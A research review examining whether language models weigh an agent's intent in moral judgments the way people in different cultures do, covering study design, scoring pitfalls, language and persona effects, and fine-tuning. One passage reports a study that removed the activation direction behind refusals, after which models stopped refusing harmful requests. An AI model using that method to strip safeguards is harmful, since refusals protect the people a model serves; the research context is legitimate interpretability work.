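Purity may be a more specific link between questionnaire results and the weight models give to intent. Dolan reports that GPT models underestimate how strongly people endorse purity, and some psychologists think people give intent less weight when they judge impure acts. A model that gave purity too little importance might therefore give intent too much weight.

Researchers disagree about whether intent matters less for impure acts. In early experiments, people thought that putting poison in a coworker's coffee was much less wrong by accident than on purpose, but that rinsing one's mouth with urine was only slightly less wrong by accident. These acts differ in more than purity, though, because rinsing with urine is also stranger and less severe than poisoning someone, and it mainly affects oneself. In 2020, Tom Kupfer and two colleagues compared 14 better-matched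 pairs of harmful and impure acts, such as pressing every button in an elevator before getting out and breaking wind there. The effect of intent was 0.51 points larger for the harmful acts, but this difference just missed statistical significance, and they concluded that intent matters equally for both kinds of act.

A 2026 replication produced almost the same estimate but reached a different conclusion. In *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, Sweetman and McManus expanded the set to 70 pairs of stories and had 226 Americans rate how wrong the acts were on a scale from 0 to 6. Participants rated deliberate acts 2.14 points more wrong than accidental ones on average, and this gap was 0.49 points larger for harmful acts than for impure ones. The difference between harmful and impure acts was 0.27 standard deviations, or 0.28 when both studies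 were pooled. With more stories, the estimate was precise enough to rule out zero. The finding in Iran that Kupfer and colleagues cite for an equal role of intent deserves similar caution if it, too, rests on the absence of a significant difference.

Intent seems to matter slightly less for impure acts than for harmful ones, at least among Americans, but the difference is too small to make purity a useful guide to the weight of intent. The replication implies an intent effect of about 2.4 points for harmful acts and 1.9 for impure ones. If a quarter of the stories in a test were about purity, as in the ten-society study, a judge who treated those stories exactly like the others would have an average intent effect of 2.39 points instead of 2.26, an increase of about 5 percent. By comparison, the intent effect for badness in the Fijian study was more than twice as large among North Americans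 as among Yasawans.

The ten-society data give another reason for doubt. Barrett and colleagues calculated how much societies differed in the effect of intent on each violation. The figure was 1.54 for theft, 0.50 for poisoning the well, 0.45 for striking someone and 0.00 for eating the forbidden food. They had reason to expect the most variation for purity violations like the forbidden food, because if intent counts least there, societies should have the most room to disagree. The choice of foods may explain part of the zero. Even so, a model's judgments of impure acts would reveal little about which society it resembles on intent. Its judgments of theft cases, such as a bag taken by mistake, would be much more informative.

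### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would need at least three groups of people: Yasawans, North Americans and Indo-Fijians. Yasawans and North Americans differ greatly in how they weigh intent. Including Indo-Fijians would let researchers distinguish a Western pattern from a high weight on intent in general, because they match North Americans when judging badness but not when judging punishment. A model with an intent share of about 0.82 for punishment would look North American, while one with a share of 0.64 would look more Indo-Fijian.

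Each model would read exactly the same stories as each group and answer the same questions on the same scale. The stories should include all four combinations of intent and outcome, since the ten-society stories have no failed attempts. Researchers should also ask how careless the agent was and whether the act was deliberate. Barrett and colleagues asked the second question, as well as how the act had affected the victim. Without these questions, a model that interprets a story differently from people could appear to weigh intent differently.

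Local versions of the stories, like those Lee and colleagues wrote, would help people take the situations seriously, but a difference between two groups could then come from the differences between the versions. Having every model judge every version would show how much the changes to the stories alone affect the judgments. The characters' names also need care. Kupfer and colleagues describe an American study in which strong partisans gave wrongdoers from the other side less credit for having acted by accident or for a good reason. If a name makes the agent seem like a neighbor to a Fijian reader and a foreigner to a Canadian reader, the comparison mixes the weight of intent with loyalty to one's own group.

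It would also help to include stories that never say "on purpose" or "by accident". Powdthavee found that models' ratings differed more between languages when a story only hinted at failing institutions than in control stories about private life. When the stories stated the failure explicitly, the difference from the control stories wasn't significant. One explanation is that explicit cues trigger a uniform answer that models learned in training. The evidence is weak, since the direct comparison between hints and explicit statements wasn't significant either. But the word "accidentally" could have the same effect, and half of the ten-society stories already avoid it by giving the agent only a motive.

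Sweetman and McManus calculated that a study with 14 stories would detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations at most 25 percent of the time. Adding people beyond about 250 makes no difference, because the result still depends on which 14 stories the researchers picked. By their estimate, 70 stories and 224 people would raise the chance to 80 percent. The same limit applies to models, so running four stories ten thousand times each would give a precise result for those stories without showing whether it holds for others. It would be more useful to vary the wording and answer labels, since Oh and Demberg concluded that sensitivity to such details undermines earlier findings about models' moral judgments.

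### Stories the models may have seen before

Barrett and colleagues published their stories and data online in 2016, so recent models may well have been trained on both. The stories used in much of the older research on models may also have been in the training data. Nie and colleagues, for example, took all their test stories from published papers. A model that recognizes such a story might give the answer that the paper reports for its participants, who are usually Western. It would then look Western because its training data included Western psychology, and it might judge an unfamiliar accident quite differently.

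Some evidence suggests that models don't simply copy moral answers. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, traced models' moral reasoning back to the training data and found little direct reproduction of training text. This is stronger evidence about models' explanations than about their ratings. A model could have learned that people forgive accidents without repeating a sentence from the paper that found it, and a rating of "4" contains no wording to trace.

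New stories are a better safeguard, and the purity replication offers a method for writing them. Sweetman and McManus wrote four new pairs for each of the original 14, keeping the structure but changing the content. In one, the elevator became a subway car in which a man named Frank pulls the emergency brake or breaks wind as he gets off. People would have to rate the new stories too, because the theft in a new story may be worse than the one in the original. If a model resembles Westerners on the published stories but not on the new ones, it is probably relying on memory.

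### When odds of 12 mean the same as odds of 5

The scoring method could also produce a false result. Suppose a model judges the ten-society stories, and high intent multiplies its odds of a harsher rating by 12. The multiplier for people was about 5. In natural logarithms, the model's effect is 2.48, while the human average is 1.62 and the standard deviation between societies is 0.51.

(2.48 − 1.62) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 1.7

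The weight the model gives to intent is 1.7 standard deviations above the average society's. If societies follow a normal distribution, only about one in 20 would give intent more weight than the model does. This alone doesn't show that the model gives intent more weight than Western societies do.

The next table shows why that could be wrong, using invented answers from 100 people and 100 runs of the model. "Neutral" counts as 0, "bad" as 1 and "very bad" as 2.

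| | Neutral | Bad | Very bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, low intent | 30 | 40 | 30 | 1.00 |
| People, high intent | 8 | 24 | 68 | 1.60 |
| Model, low intent | 11 | 77 | 12 | 1.01 |
| Model, high intent | 1 | 37 | 62 | 1.61 |

High intent makes the average rating 0.60 points harsher for both people and the model. It raises the odds of a "very bad" rating by a factor of 5 among people, from 30:70 to 68:32, and by a factor of 12 in the model, from 12:88 to 62:38. The factors differ because the model's answers to each story are more alike, and the change in odds depends on the size of the shift relative to the spread of the answers. If the spread were half as large as people's and the shift were the same, the logarithm of the factor would double, so a factor of 5 would become about 25.

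Real models can be far more uniform than that. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) asked GPT-3.5 how much blame the company chairman in Knobe's story deserves for a harmful side effect. Every run answered "a lot of blame", and the researchers had to abandon their planned analysis. Because no run gave a different answer, the odds of that answer are infinite, and a multiplier based on them would be meaningless.

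The difference between average ratings doesn't have this problem. Barrett and colleagues also published these differences for each society, so researchers could compare a model with people on the original stories without collecting new human data.

Averages treat the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 5 to 6, and they hide differences when many answers are at the end of the scale. In Sweetman and McManus's data, the ratings bunched at 0 and 6. An analysis that used only the order of the answers raised the difference between harmful and impure acts from 0.27 to 0.39 standard deviations, and made the result of the 2020 study statistically significant. Models often give bad acts extreme ratings, so researchers testing them should choose wrongs that are serious but not monstrous. They should also publish how often each answer occurred, so that others can check whether a difference comes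 from the averages, the spread or the end of the scale.

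## Do other languages or cultural personas change the weighting?

Researchers have tested how languages and personas affect models' moral answers, but none of the model studies in this section varied what the person being judged intended. They therefore don't directly show whether a chatbot asked for moral advice in Hindi, or told to answer as a Fijian villager, would weigh intent more like Hindi speakers or Fijian villagers do. The only direct evidence on how language affects the weight of intent comes from studies of people, and it is mixed.

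### People judging in a foreign language

Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2016), in *Foreign Language Affects the Contribution of Intentions and Outcomes to Moral Judgment*, randomly assigned 107 native speakers of Italian or German to receive stories in their own language or in English, which they had learned at school. Three stories combined a good outcome with a doubtful motive. A fashion company gives clothes to charity, which boosts its sales. A wealthy man donates an inheritance so that his children won't fight over it. A couple adopts a disabled child, which entitles them to state payments.

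In a second study, 144 Italian students read two stories in which a good intention leads to a bad outcome. Cristiano gives a homeless man his only jacket, and two strangers beat the man up because they think he stole it. Giorgio gives a poor boy money for food, but the boy buys drugs and dies of an overdose. The table shows the average ratings of how morally good the actions were.

| Stories | Scale | Native language | Foreign language |
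|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful motive, good outcome | 0–9 | 5.92 | 6.56 |
| Helpful act, no motive mentioned | 0–9 | 7.01 | 6.81 |
| Good intention, bad outcome | 0–10 | 7.46 | 6.87 |

The differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant, but the middle one is not. In English, participants thought better of people with doubtful motives whose actions turned out well, and worse of people with good intentions whose actions turned out badly. Geipel and colleagues conclude that using a foreign language reduces the weight people give to intentions relative to outcomes.

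The first and last rows correspond to attempted and accidental harm in Grace's story. The study has no stories in which a bad intention leads to a bad outcome, so it can't provide an intent share, but it does allow a rough estimate of the change. The two shifts narrow the gap between the mixed cases by about 1.2 points. If intended harm and the neutral act were 8 points apart, as they are for judge A, the share would fall by 1.2 ÷ 16, or about 0.08. By comparison, North Americans and Yasawans differed by 0.26 on badness.

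Each study has a weakness. The adoption story never says that the couple wants the money, so readers have to infer it. People reading in English may have rated the couple more generously because they missed the hint, even if they cared just as much about motives. The second study's stories state the intentions plainly, but it has no control stories. Its ratings also moved toward the middle of the scale, which could mean that some participants understood less, although Geipel and colleagues told them to answer only if they fully understood.

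Geipel and colleagues suggest two possible causes. A foreign language may weaken the emotions that a good or bad motive arouses, or reading it may take up mental effort needed to consider intentions. The second explanation fits earlier findings that mentally overloaded people pay less attention to intent.

Later experiments found little support for the effect. *The role of intentions and outcomes in the foreign language effect*, a 2019 study by the psychologist Albert Costa and colleagues, varied both intentions and outcomes and asked people about damage, cause, wrongness, responsibility and punishment. People gave intentions less weight when assessing damage in a foreign language, but otherwise they weighed intentions and outcomes about as they did in their native language. *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making* (Vives, Aparici and Costa, 2018) reports six studies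 of biases that don't stem directly from emotion. The studies found no evidence that a foreign language changes outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out.

A more recent result is closer to that of Geipel and colleagues. The review *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment by Hu and Navarrete (2025) in which people using a foreign language found malicious lies more acceptable and white lies less acceptable. The two kinds of lie differ mainly in motive, so motive seems to have mattered less. However, a drift in ratings toward the middle of the scale would again produce the same pattern. Since Costa and colleagues varied both factors and found little change, a foreign language probably has at most a small effect on how people weigh intent.

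### Translating the dilemma

Most language models learned from more English than any other language. The simplest way to test whether language changes the weighting is to give a model the same dilemma in two languages. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025) did this in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, using 847 posts from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used. Five models judged each post in English and in a Chinese translation.

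The models were more lenient than the forum even in English. The majority of models cleared 36 percent of the posters the forum had blamed, but blamed only 10 percent of those it had cleared. In Chinese, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 became more lenient still. Their rate of blaming posters the forum had blamed fell by more than 20 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. DeepSeek R1 had also translated the posts and could have softened the stories in doing so.

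Li and colleagues did not vary intent, and ratings that are uniformly milder in Chinese would leave the intent share unchanged.

With yes-or-no verdicts like those on the forum, however, greater leniency can look like a change in weighting. Suppose judge A, whose four ratings were 9, 8, 4 and 1, finds Grace at fault whenever the rating is at least 5. That makes her at fault for intended and attempted harm but not for the accident or the neutral act. If "at fault" counts as 1 and "not at fault" as 0, the intent share is 1. If judge A instead requires a rating of 9, Grace is at fault only for intended harm, and the share drops to 0.5 even though the ratings haven't changed. A study of how language affects the weight of intent should therefore collect ratings, or at least check how often the model finds fault overall.

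### Reading in one language, reasoning in another

When a model judges a story written in Chinese, it usually also reasons in Chinese, so a change in its judgment could come from the language of the story or the language of the reasoning. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated the two by testing nine models on all four combinations of English and Chinese. The stories were the same Reddit posts plus 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese collection. In one of the Reddit dilemmas, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

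On the Reddit posts, switching the language of reasoning changed the proportion of people found at fault by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for switching the language of the story. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same, at 6.9 and 3.3. Repeating the test with Google Translate instead of a language model produced a similar ratio, so the translator probably isn't the cause of the difference.

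The language of the story still matters more than these figures suggest, because they measure only the net change. When Li and colleagues counted individual verdicts, changing the story's language flipped about as many as changing the language of reasoning in most models. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story's language flipped more verdicts in four of the nine models. It seems to flip verdicts in both directions, so many cancel out, while changing the language of reasoning flips more of them in the same direction.

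Li and colleagues also examined whether the models' priorities changed across the four language conditions. Five language models rated how prominent each of the MFQ-2's six values was in every story, with authority split into family and social authority. The researchers then estimated how strongly each value predicted a verdict of fault. The order of the values was similar in all four conditions (average rank correlation 0.88), while the models' general severity shifted. Intent isn't one of the values, so a model could rank them the same way in each condition and still change how much it excuses accidents.

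The cause of the greater leniency is unclear. Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as English reasoning, and lenient verdicts tended to follow shorter reasoning, so the models may have been more lenient because they considered the case less thoroughly rather than because they applied a different norm. Some Chinese models also often did not reason in English about a Chinese story when instructed to, but the language of reasoning still had the larger effect among the models that mostly complied.

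### Do answers move toward the speakers' own?

A model's answers can vary between languages without becoming more like those of each language's speakers. Farid and colleagues tested this with 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Some dilemmas were translated from English or Chinese collections, while others came with judgments from native speakers of each of the six languages. The researchers asked the models whether an act was permissible and compared the answers with people's. The dilemmas did not systematically vary intent.

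The models did best in English, even when native speakers of each language had supplied the answers. On a score that reaches 1 when every answer matches, they got 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On the dilemmas from China, they did slightly better in Russian than in Chinese. The low Hindi score is no evidence that asking in Hindi brings out what Hindi speakers think. The models may have misunderstood the language, or Hindi speakers may have disagreed more among themselves, which would make the majority's answer harder to predict.

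Farid and colleagues also had another model classify the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, the best performer. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences, was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties was most common. A utilitarian can judge an act by the consequences the agent could expect, and would then excuse Grace for an accident nobody could have foreseen, so this result doesn't show that the model would give intent less weight in the other five languages than in Hindi.

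Questionnaires give similar results. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave the MFQ-2 to four older models, 100 times in each of eight languages. The MFQ-2 doesn't vary intent. All four models scored higher on care, loyalty and purity in English, French, Spanish and Russian than in Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese. For example, Llama 3.1 averaged 3.36 for loyalty in the first group of languages and 2.67 in the second.

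Aksoy compared the models with 100 people in each of six languages, and the models matched people most closely in English and least closely in Arabic and Japanese. This makes it hard to accept Aksoy's interpretation of the variation as evidence that the models adapt to each language instead of imposing English norms. If the models had adapted to Arabic speakers' values, asking in Arabic should have brought their answers closer to those speakers' answers. The low scores in Arabic instead resemble the finding by Zewail and colleagues that models underestimate moral concern in countries such as Morocco.

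Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested whether changing a model's language reproduces the differences between people's answers in different countries. They asked GPT-4o-mini 13 questions about how justifiable various acts are, in the languages that interviewers had used in each country. Its answers varied by language, but the differences between Western and other countries were mostly smaller than in people's answers, and the differences within each group were slightly larger. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers in all languages stayed within the range typical of Western countries. Its answers condemned bribery and tax fraud almost everywhere. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's did.

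Part of the problem is that a language is a poor stand-in for a country. Interviewers used only Arabic in Egypt, Iraq and Morocco, so the model's answers for those three countries are the same by design. Even a model that perfectly reproduced the average Arabic speaker's views couldn't show how Egyptians and Moroccans differ. In Kenya, 86 percent of the interviews were in English, so the model's "Kenyan" answers are mostly its English ones.

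### Stories that only hint

Powdthavee tested whether a language carries traces of how well public institutions work where it is spoken. People who have to deal with corrupt officials may be more tolerant of bribery, and a model trained on what they write might pick this up. The study used nine languages, ranging from Danish (89 on an index where higher numbers mean less corruption) to Bengali (23). Six models rated how acceptable various acts were on a scale from 1 to 5.

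The first study named the institutions openly, such as in a question about an informal payment to an official for a permit. Its 48,128 ratings supported none of the predictions. Ratings of such acts varied no more between languages than ratings in control stories about private life, and the differences didn't correspond to the quality of institutions.

The second study added stories that only hinted at the institutional problem. For each story, Powdthavee measured how much the models' ratings varied between languages by taking the standard deviation of the nine languages' average ratings. Ratings varied more between languages for the 15 stories that hinted at the problem than for the nine control stories, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations of the per-story values (p = .007). For the 15 stories that named the problem, the difference from the control stories was 0.6 standard deviations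 and not significant.

If explicit wording triggers a uniform trained answer, as Powdthavee suggests, answers to hinted stories should vary more between languages than answers to explicit ones. This was Powdthavee's main preregistered comparison, and it did not reach statistical significance (p = .086, threshold .05). The differences between languages were also modest, with standard deviations ranging from 0.04 to 0.34 points across the hinted stories.

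Other features of the design could have produced the pattern. No control story merely hinted at a private wrong, so vagueness may be responsible. A model has to fill in more of a vague story, and it may do so differently in each language for reasons unrelated to institutions. The explicit and control stories also came in two translations, one literal and one freer, but the hinted stories came only in a literal one. If the analysis averaged over both translations, it would have reduced the effect of chance wording in the explicit and control stories but not in the hinted ones.

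The differences also did not clearly follow the quality of institutions. Across all 36 pairs of languages, the correlation between how far apart the institutions were and how far apart the ratings were was only 0.16 and not significant. When Powdthavee dropped Chinese, it rose to 0.52 and became significant. There were reasons to treat Chinese as an exception, including Haslett and colleagues' finding that models lean toward American values even in Chinese. But Powdthavee decided to drop it after seeing the results, and therefore treats the stronger correlation as a hypothesis to test in a new study.

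None of these stories varied intent. If a study did vary it but only hinted at the motive, the model might infer different intentions in different languages. Its judgments could then shift between languages even if it gave intent the same weight in both.

### Answering as someone else

Personas can change the culture without changing the language. Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, told OpenAI models to answer survey questions as an average person from a given country. With GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, this brought the answers closer to those of people in 71 to 81 percent of countries and territories. This result is compatible with the small persona effects in the study by Haslett and colleagues, because a country counts as improved even if the improvement is small.

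Aksoy describes a study by Simmons (2023) in which models imitated the moral values of American liberals and conservatives. Both groups write a great deal in English about their moral views, so a model's success at imitating them is weak evidence that it could imitate Yasawans, who appear in far less of its training text.

The effects of persona and language are also easy to confuse. To get models to reason in Chinese, Li and colleagues told them that they were native Chinese speakers who think only in Chinese. This assigns an identity along with a language, so some of the effect of reasoning language may come from the persona. When the researchers told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the shift became smaller but didn't disappear, which suggests that the persona accounts for only part of it.

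A persona prompt also changes the task from giving an opinion to estimating someone else's. An accurate answer as a Fijian villager would therefore show knowledge of Fiji, not how the model weighs intent without a persona.

No published test appears to combine cultural personas with stories about accidental harm. The closest experiments with other languages also lack stories that could test how models weigh intent against outcome. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) compared ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet with 1,675 Persian-English bilinguals from earlier studies, some of whom had judged in their second language. Most of its 12 scenarios ask whether to sacrifice or endanger someone to save others, and none contrasts deliberate harm with an accident.

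### Knowledge, skill or stereotype?

If researchers ran the four versions of Grace's story in several languages and with several personas, they might find that the intent share changed. That change could reflect how people in the culture weigh intent, a stereotype of them, or the model's poorer comprehension of the language.

The second possibility, poor comprehension, can look like a culture that focuses on outcomes. Suppose judge A is reading in a weak language and misreads what Grace believes one time in five, mistaking sugar for poison or poison for sugar. In the order of the first table, the average ratings change from 9, 8, 4 and 1 to 8.0, 6.6, 5.0 and 2.4. The intent effect falls from 6 to 3.6 while the outcome effect stays at 2, so the intent share falls from 0.75 to 0.64, even though judge A still weighs intent as heavily as before.

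If the judge misread outcomes as often as beliefs, both effects would shrink equally and the share would stay the same. But beliefs are probably easier to misread, since "her friend dies" is simpler than "she thinks the powder is sugar". Misreading would have to be very common to explain a large difference. A judge with the North Americans' effects in the Fijian study would have to misread the belief in about a third of stories to reach the Yasawans' share for badness. Researchers could easily detect that much misreading by asking the model what the agent believed.

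Language skill seems to matter in people too. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 57 studies of bilinguals facing moral dilemmas. When the choice involved using force on the victim, people with intermediate skill in the foreign language were consistently more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Among highly skilled speakers, the effect was inconsistent. However, 86 percent of the studies relied entirely on people's ratings of their own skill, and these dilemmas don't measure how much weight people give to intent. Even so, comparing weaker and stronger models in the same language would be a useful test, because a shift caused by poor comprehension should fade as models improve.

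Dolan compares the way models fill gaps in their knowledge of a culture to the way people stereotype groups they rarely meet. A model might have learned that Westerners care about individual intentions and that communal societies care about consequences. It would then give intent less weight for any communal society, including those where people weigh intent heavily.

Fiji is unusually good for distinguishing the three explanations, because Yasawans and Indo-Fijians both live communally but have very different intent shares for badness (0.41 and 0.67). The table shows how a model's share should change under each explanation from its ordinary English value, assumed to be close to 0.67. Most Indo-Fijians speak Fiji Hindi, and models were probably trained on little text in either local language.

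| If the cause is | Yasawan persona, in English | Indo-Fijian persona, in English | Fijian, no persona | Fiji Hindi, no persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural knowledge | falls | stays | falls | stays |
| Weaker skill | stays | stays | falls | falls |
| Stereotype | falls | falls | may fall | may fall |

Testing the two personas in English separates knowledge from stereotype, and comparing the results with those in the local languages shows whether comprehension is the problem. The 2026 review describes a similar experiment on bilinguals, which tested native Spanish speakers in English and native English speakers in Spanish. The effect appeared in both groups, so it came from using a foreign language rather than from anything particular to Spanish or English.

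Asking a model to judge both accidents and self-defense as a Yasawan would test its cultural knowledge more strictly. A model that knew how Yasawans judge would treat accidents more harshly in that role but still accept self-defense as an excuse. A model with only a general idea that villagers ignore reasons would probably give both excuses less weight.

The causes may differ between languages. The Hindi and Arabic results are what one would expect if the models were less skilled in those languages. Lack of skill is a less convincing explanation for Chinese, because the models that changed most when Li and colleagues translated the Reddit posts were DeepSeek and Qwen, which come from Chinese companies. Knowledge of Chinese norms could explain that change, but so could the shorter reasoning.

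Companies may also train a model to handle certain subjects differently in one language. Powdthavee's second study found that, in Chinese, DeepSeek rated acts involving institutions as less acceptable than four Western models did. It didn't differ clearly from them on private wrongs in Chinese, or on the same institutional acts in English. Powdthavee suspects that political content moderation caused the difference. Such moderation probably wouldn't affect the story of Grace's coffee, but it might affect one about an official who causes an accident.

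Even the result in the table that indicates cultural knowledge could come from the published Fijian paper rather than from wider knowledge of the two groups. Researchers could rule this out by repeating the test with two neighboring groups whose judgments nobody has published.

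## Can fine-tuning or more balanced data change the weighting?

Unlike a change of language or persona in the prompt, training changes the model itself. Nobody seems to have measured a model's intent share before and after training, but several experiments have measured related judgments about whether an act was intentional, which beings have minds, and what people in different countries value.

### The Knobe effect before and after fine-tuning

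The closest evidence concerns the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a foreseen side effect intentional when it is bad but not when it is good. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested base and fine-tuned versions of open Llama, Mistral and Gemma models on 80 short stories, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally.

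The researchers ran every story 283 times on each model, varying the randomness of the output between runs. They chose 283 to match the number of people in an earlier study that used the same stories. They then subtracted the average rating for helpful side effects from the average for harmful ones. The table shows this gap for the three main models and three others of different sizes. For the models, the last three columns describe the fine-tuned versions. The human figures come from a study in which 22 people rated 20 of the 80 stories.

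| | Gap in base model | Harmful side effects | Helpful side effects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
| People | | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

The gap was small in every base model and larger in every fine-tuned version. Raimondi and colleagues write that models often amplify human biases, but only the two larger Gemma models had a bigger gap than people did. The fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models had about half the human gap. Model size made a large difference in Gemma but almost none in Llama.

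It is less clear that the base models lacked the bias. A base model has no training in answering questions, so when asked for a number, it may give one that has little to do with the story. Its averages for harmful and helpful side effects would then be similar whatever it had learned about intent. Raimondi and colleagues suspect that the asymmetry was latent in the base models and that fine-tuning brought it out by rewarding coherent and consistent answers. If they are right, the bias comes from human writing. A simple check would be to show the base models a few worked examples before each story, which would teach them the format without further training.

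### Which people are the yardstick?

Twenty-two people are a small group to compare models with. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) put Knobe's original story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. In the story, a company chairman approves a plan purely for profit after hearing that it will also harm the environment or, in the other version, help it. Of those who read the harm version, 90.5 percent said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 7.5 percent of those who read the help version said he had helped it intentionally. In Knobe's 2003 study of 78 people, the figures were 82 and 23 percent.

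If a yes counts as 10 and a no as 0, the German gap is 8.3 points, larger than any model's. The story and answer format differ from those in the model experiment, so this comparison isn't fair either. But it means that whether a model exaggerates the Knobe effect depends heavily on which human figure one picks.

The German data may also show an effect of culture. After adjustment for other characteristics, the gap between the two versions was about 20 percentage points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among natives, while second-generation immigrants did not differ clearly from natives. Growing up elsewhere might explain this, but so might reading the story in a second language. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat such differences as hypotheses for later studies.

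### Patching one layer

Raimondi and colleagues also looked for where in the model fine-tuning had its effect. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, the activations, and passes it to the next. The researchers used layer patching, which copies the activations at one layer from one model into another. They ran a story through the base model up to a given layer, inserted the activations into the fine-tuned model at the same point, and let its remaining layers produce the rating. They repeated this for each layer.

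At the most effective layer, the gap fell from 1.60 to 0 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0 in Mistral-7B, and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the bias is located in a small set of middle-to-late layers, where the activations for harmful and helpful stories also differed most.

If patching reduces the gap to zero, that shows the upper fine-tuned layers don't produce the Knobe effect on their own, but not that a single layer contains it. The activations at any layer carry the contributions of all earlier layers, so replacing them at layer 11, for example, removes the contributions of every fine-tuned layer up to that point. The patched model is then in effect the base model up to layer 11 and the fine-tuned model above it.

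A zero gap also doesn't guarantee sensible ratings, since a model that rated every story a 5 would have no gap either. The patch left the models' general abilities largely intact, with average scores on four general benchmarks at most 1.5 percentage points below those of the fine-tuned versions. But some individual scores changed more. Mistral lost almost 10 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and gained 6 on a test of general knowledge. The patch evidently undid other effects of fine-tuning along with the moral one.

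These experiments show that ordinary fine-tuning can change how a model attributes intent even when nobody set out to change it, but they don't show whose culture the change reflects. Researchers have found the Knobe effect in several countries, so acquiring it doesn't make a model more Western.

Raimondi and colleagues asked about intention but not blame, so their results also don't show how much intent counts once the model has attributed it. The German survey asked about both. On a scale from 1 to 6, people who thought the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally rated his blame at 5.34 on average, compared with 3.70 among those who thought he hadn't. If fine-tuning moves a model from seeing the harm as unintentional to seeing it as intentional, the model may blame the chairman more even though it gives intent the same weight as before.

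### Safety training and other minds

Companies also train models not to claim that they are conscious or have feelings. If this training made models worse at thinking about minds in general, it could also make them worse at weighing intent, which requires working out what people believe and want.

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, tested this with two Gemma models and one Llama model. They found the direction in the activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and removed it, rather than retraining the models without safety training. The models then stopped refusing harmful requests. The researchers next gave them a questionnaire about how far various things, such as a cheetah, a robot or the ocean, have minds.

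With their safety training intact, the models attributed less mind to animals than 500 people in the United States did. Removing the safety direction raised the models' ratings of animals by 1.62 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the ratings stayed below the human average. After the removal, accuracy on three tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs changed by −4.2 to +2.4 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The largest change was a drop, so if safety training had any effect on this ability, it probably helped.

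A model with safety training should therefore still be able to work out that Grace thinks the powder is sugar. Kim and colleagues did not test how much weight the models give such a belief when judging an action. They did find that removing the safety direction made the models much more likely to express belief in God. If safety training discourages supernatural beliefs in general, this could matter in places like Yasawa, where people attribute some deaths to sorcery. A model may see only an accident where a villager would suspect a hidden intention.

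### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning for a particular culture usually starts from the World Values Survey. In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) took 50 of its questions, used GPT-4 to reword each about ten times, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the typical answers of nine cultures, including Arabic, Korean and Turkish ones. Each version cost about $6 to train. The researchers tested the versions on 59 collections of texts, mostly by asking whether a text was offensive, hateful or otherwise abusive. The fine-tuned versions beat ordinary GPT-3.5 by 8.1 percent on average.

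Training on a questionnaire thus improved performance on a quite different task. But recognizing an insult is very different from judging a person who has hurt someone by mistake, and the improvement may have little to do with culture. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to smaller open models in *From Surveys to Narratives*. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B improved from 23.8 to 27.2 on a 100-point measure of accuracy, but it also gave fewer unusable answers, so part of what it learned was to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned version got slightly worse.

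If training had taught each version its own culture's values, the Korean version, for example, should have done best on Korean texts. Adilazuarda and colleagues tested this by dividing the score of each culture's own version by the best score any version achieved on that culture's texts, then averaging the results. An average of 1 would mean that every culture's own version did best. The instruction-tuned Llama model averaged 0.76. Adding short stories about everyday social norms to the training data raised Llama's average to 0.89 but added only 0.02 for each of Gemma and Qwen. Stories may teach some models more about a culture than survey answers do.

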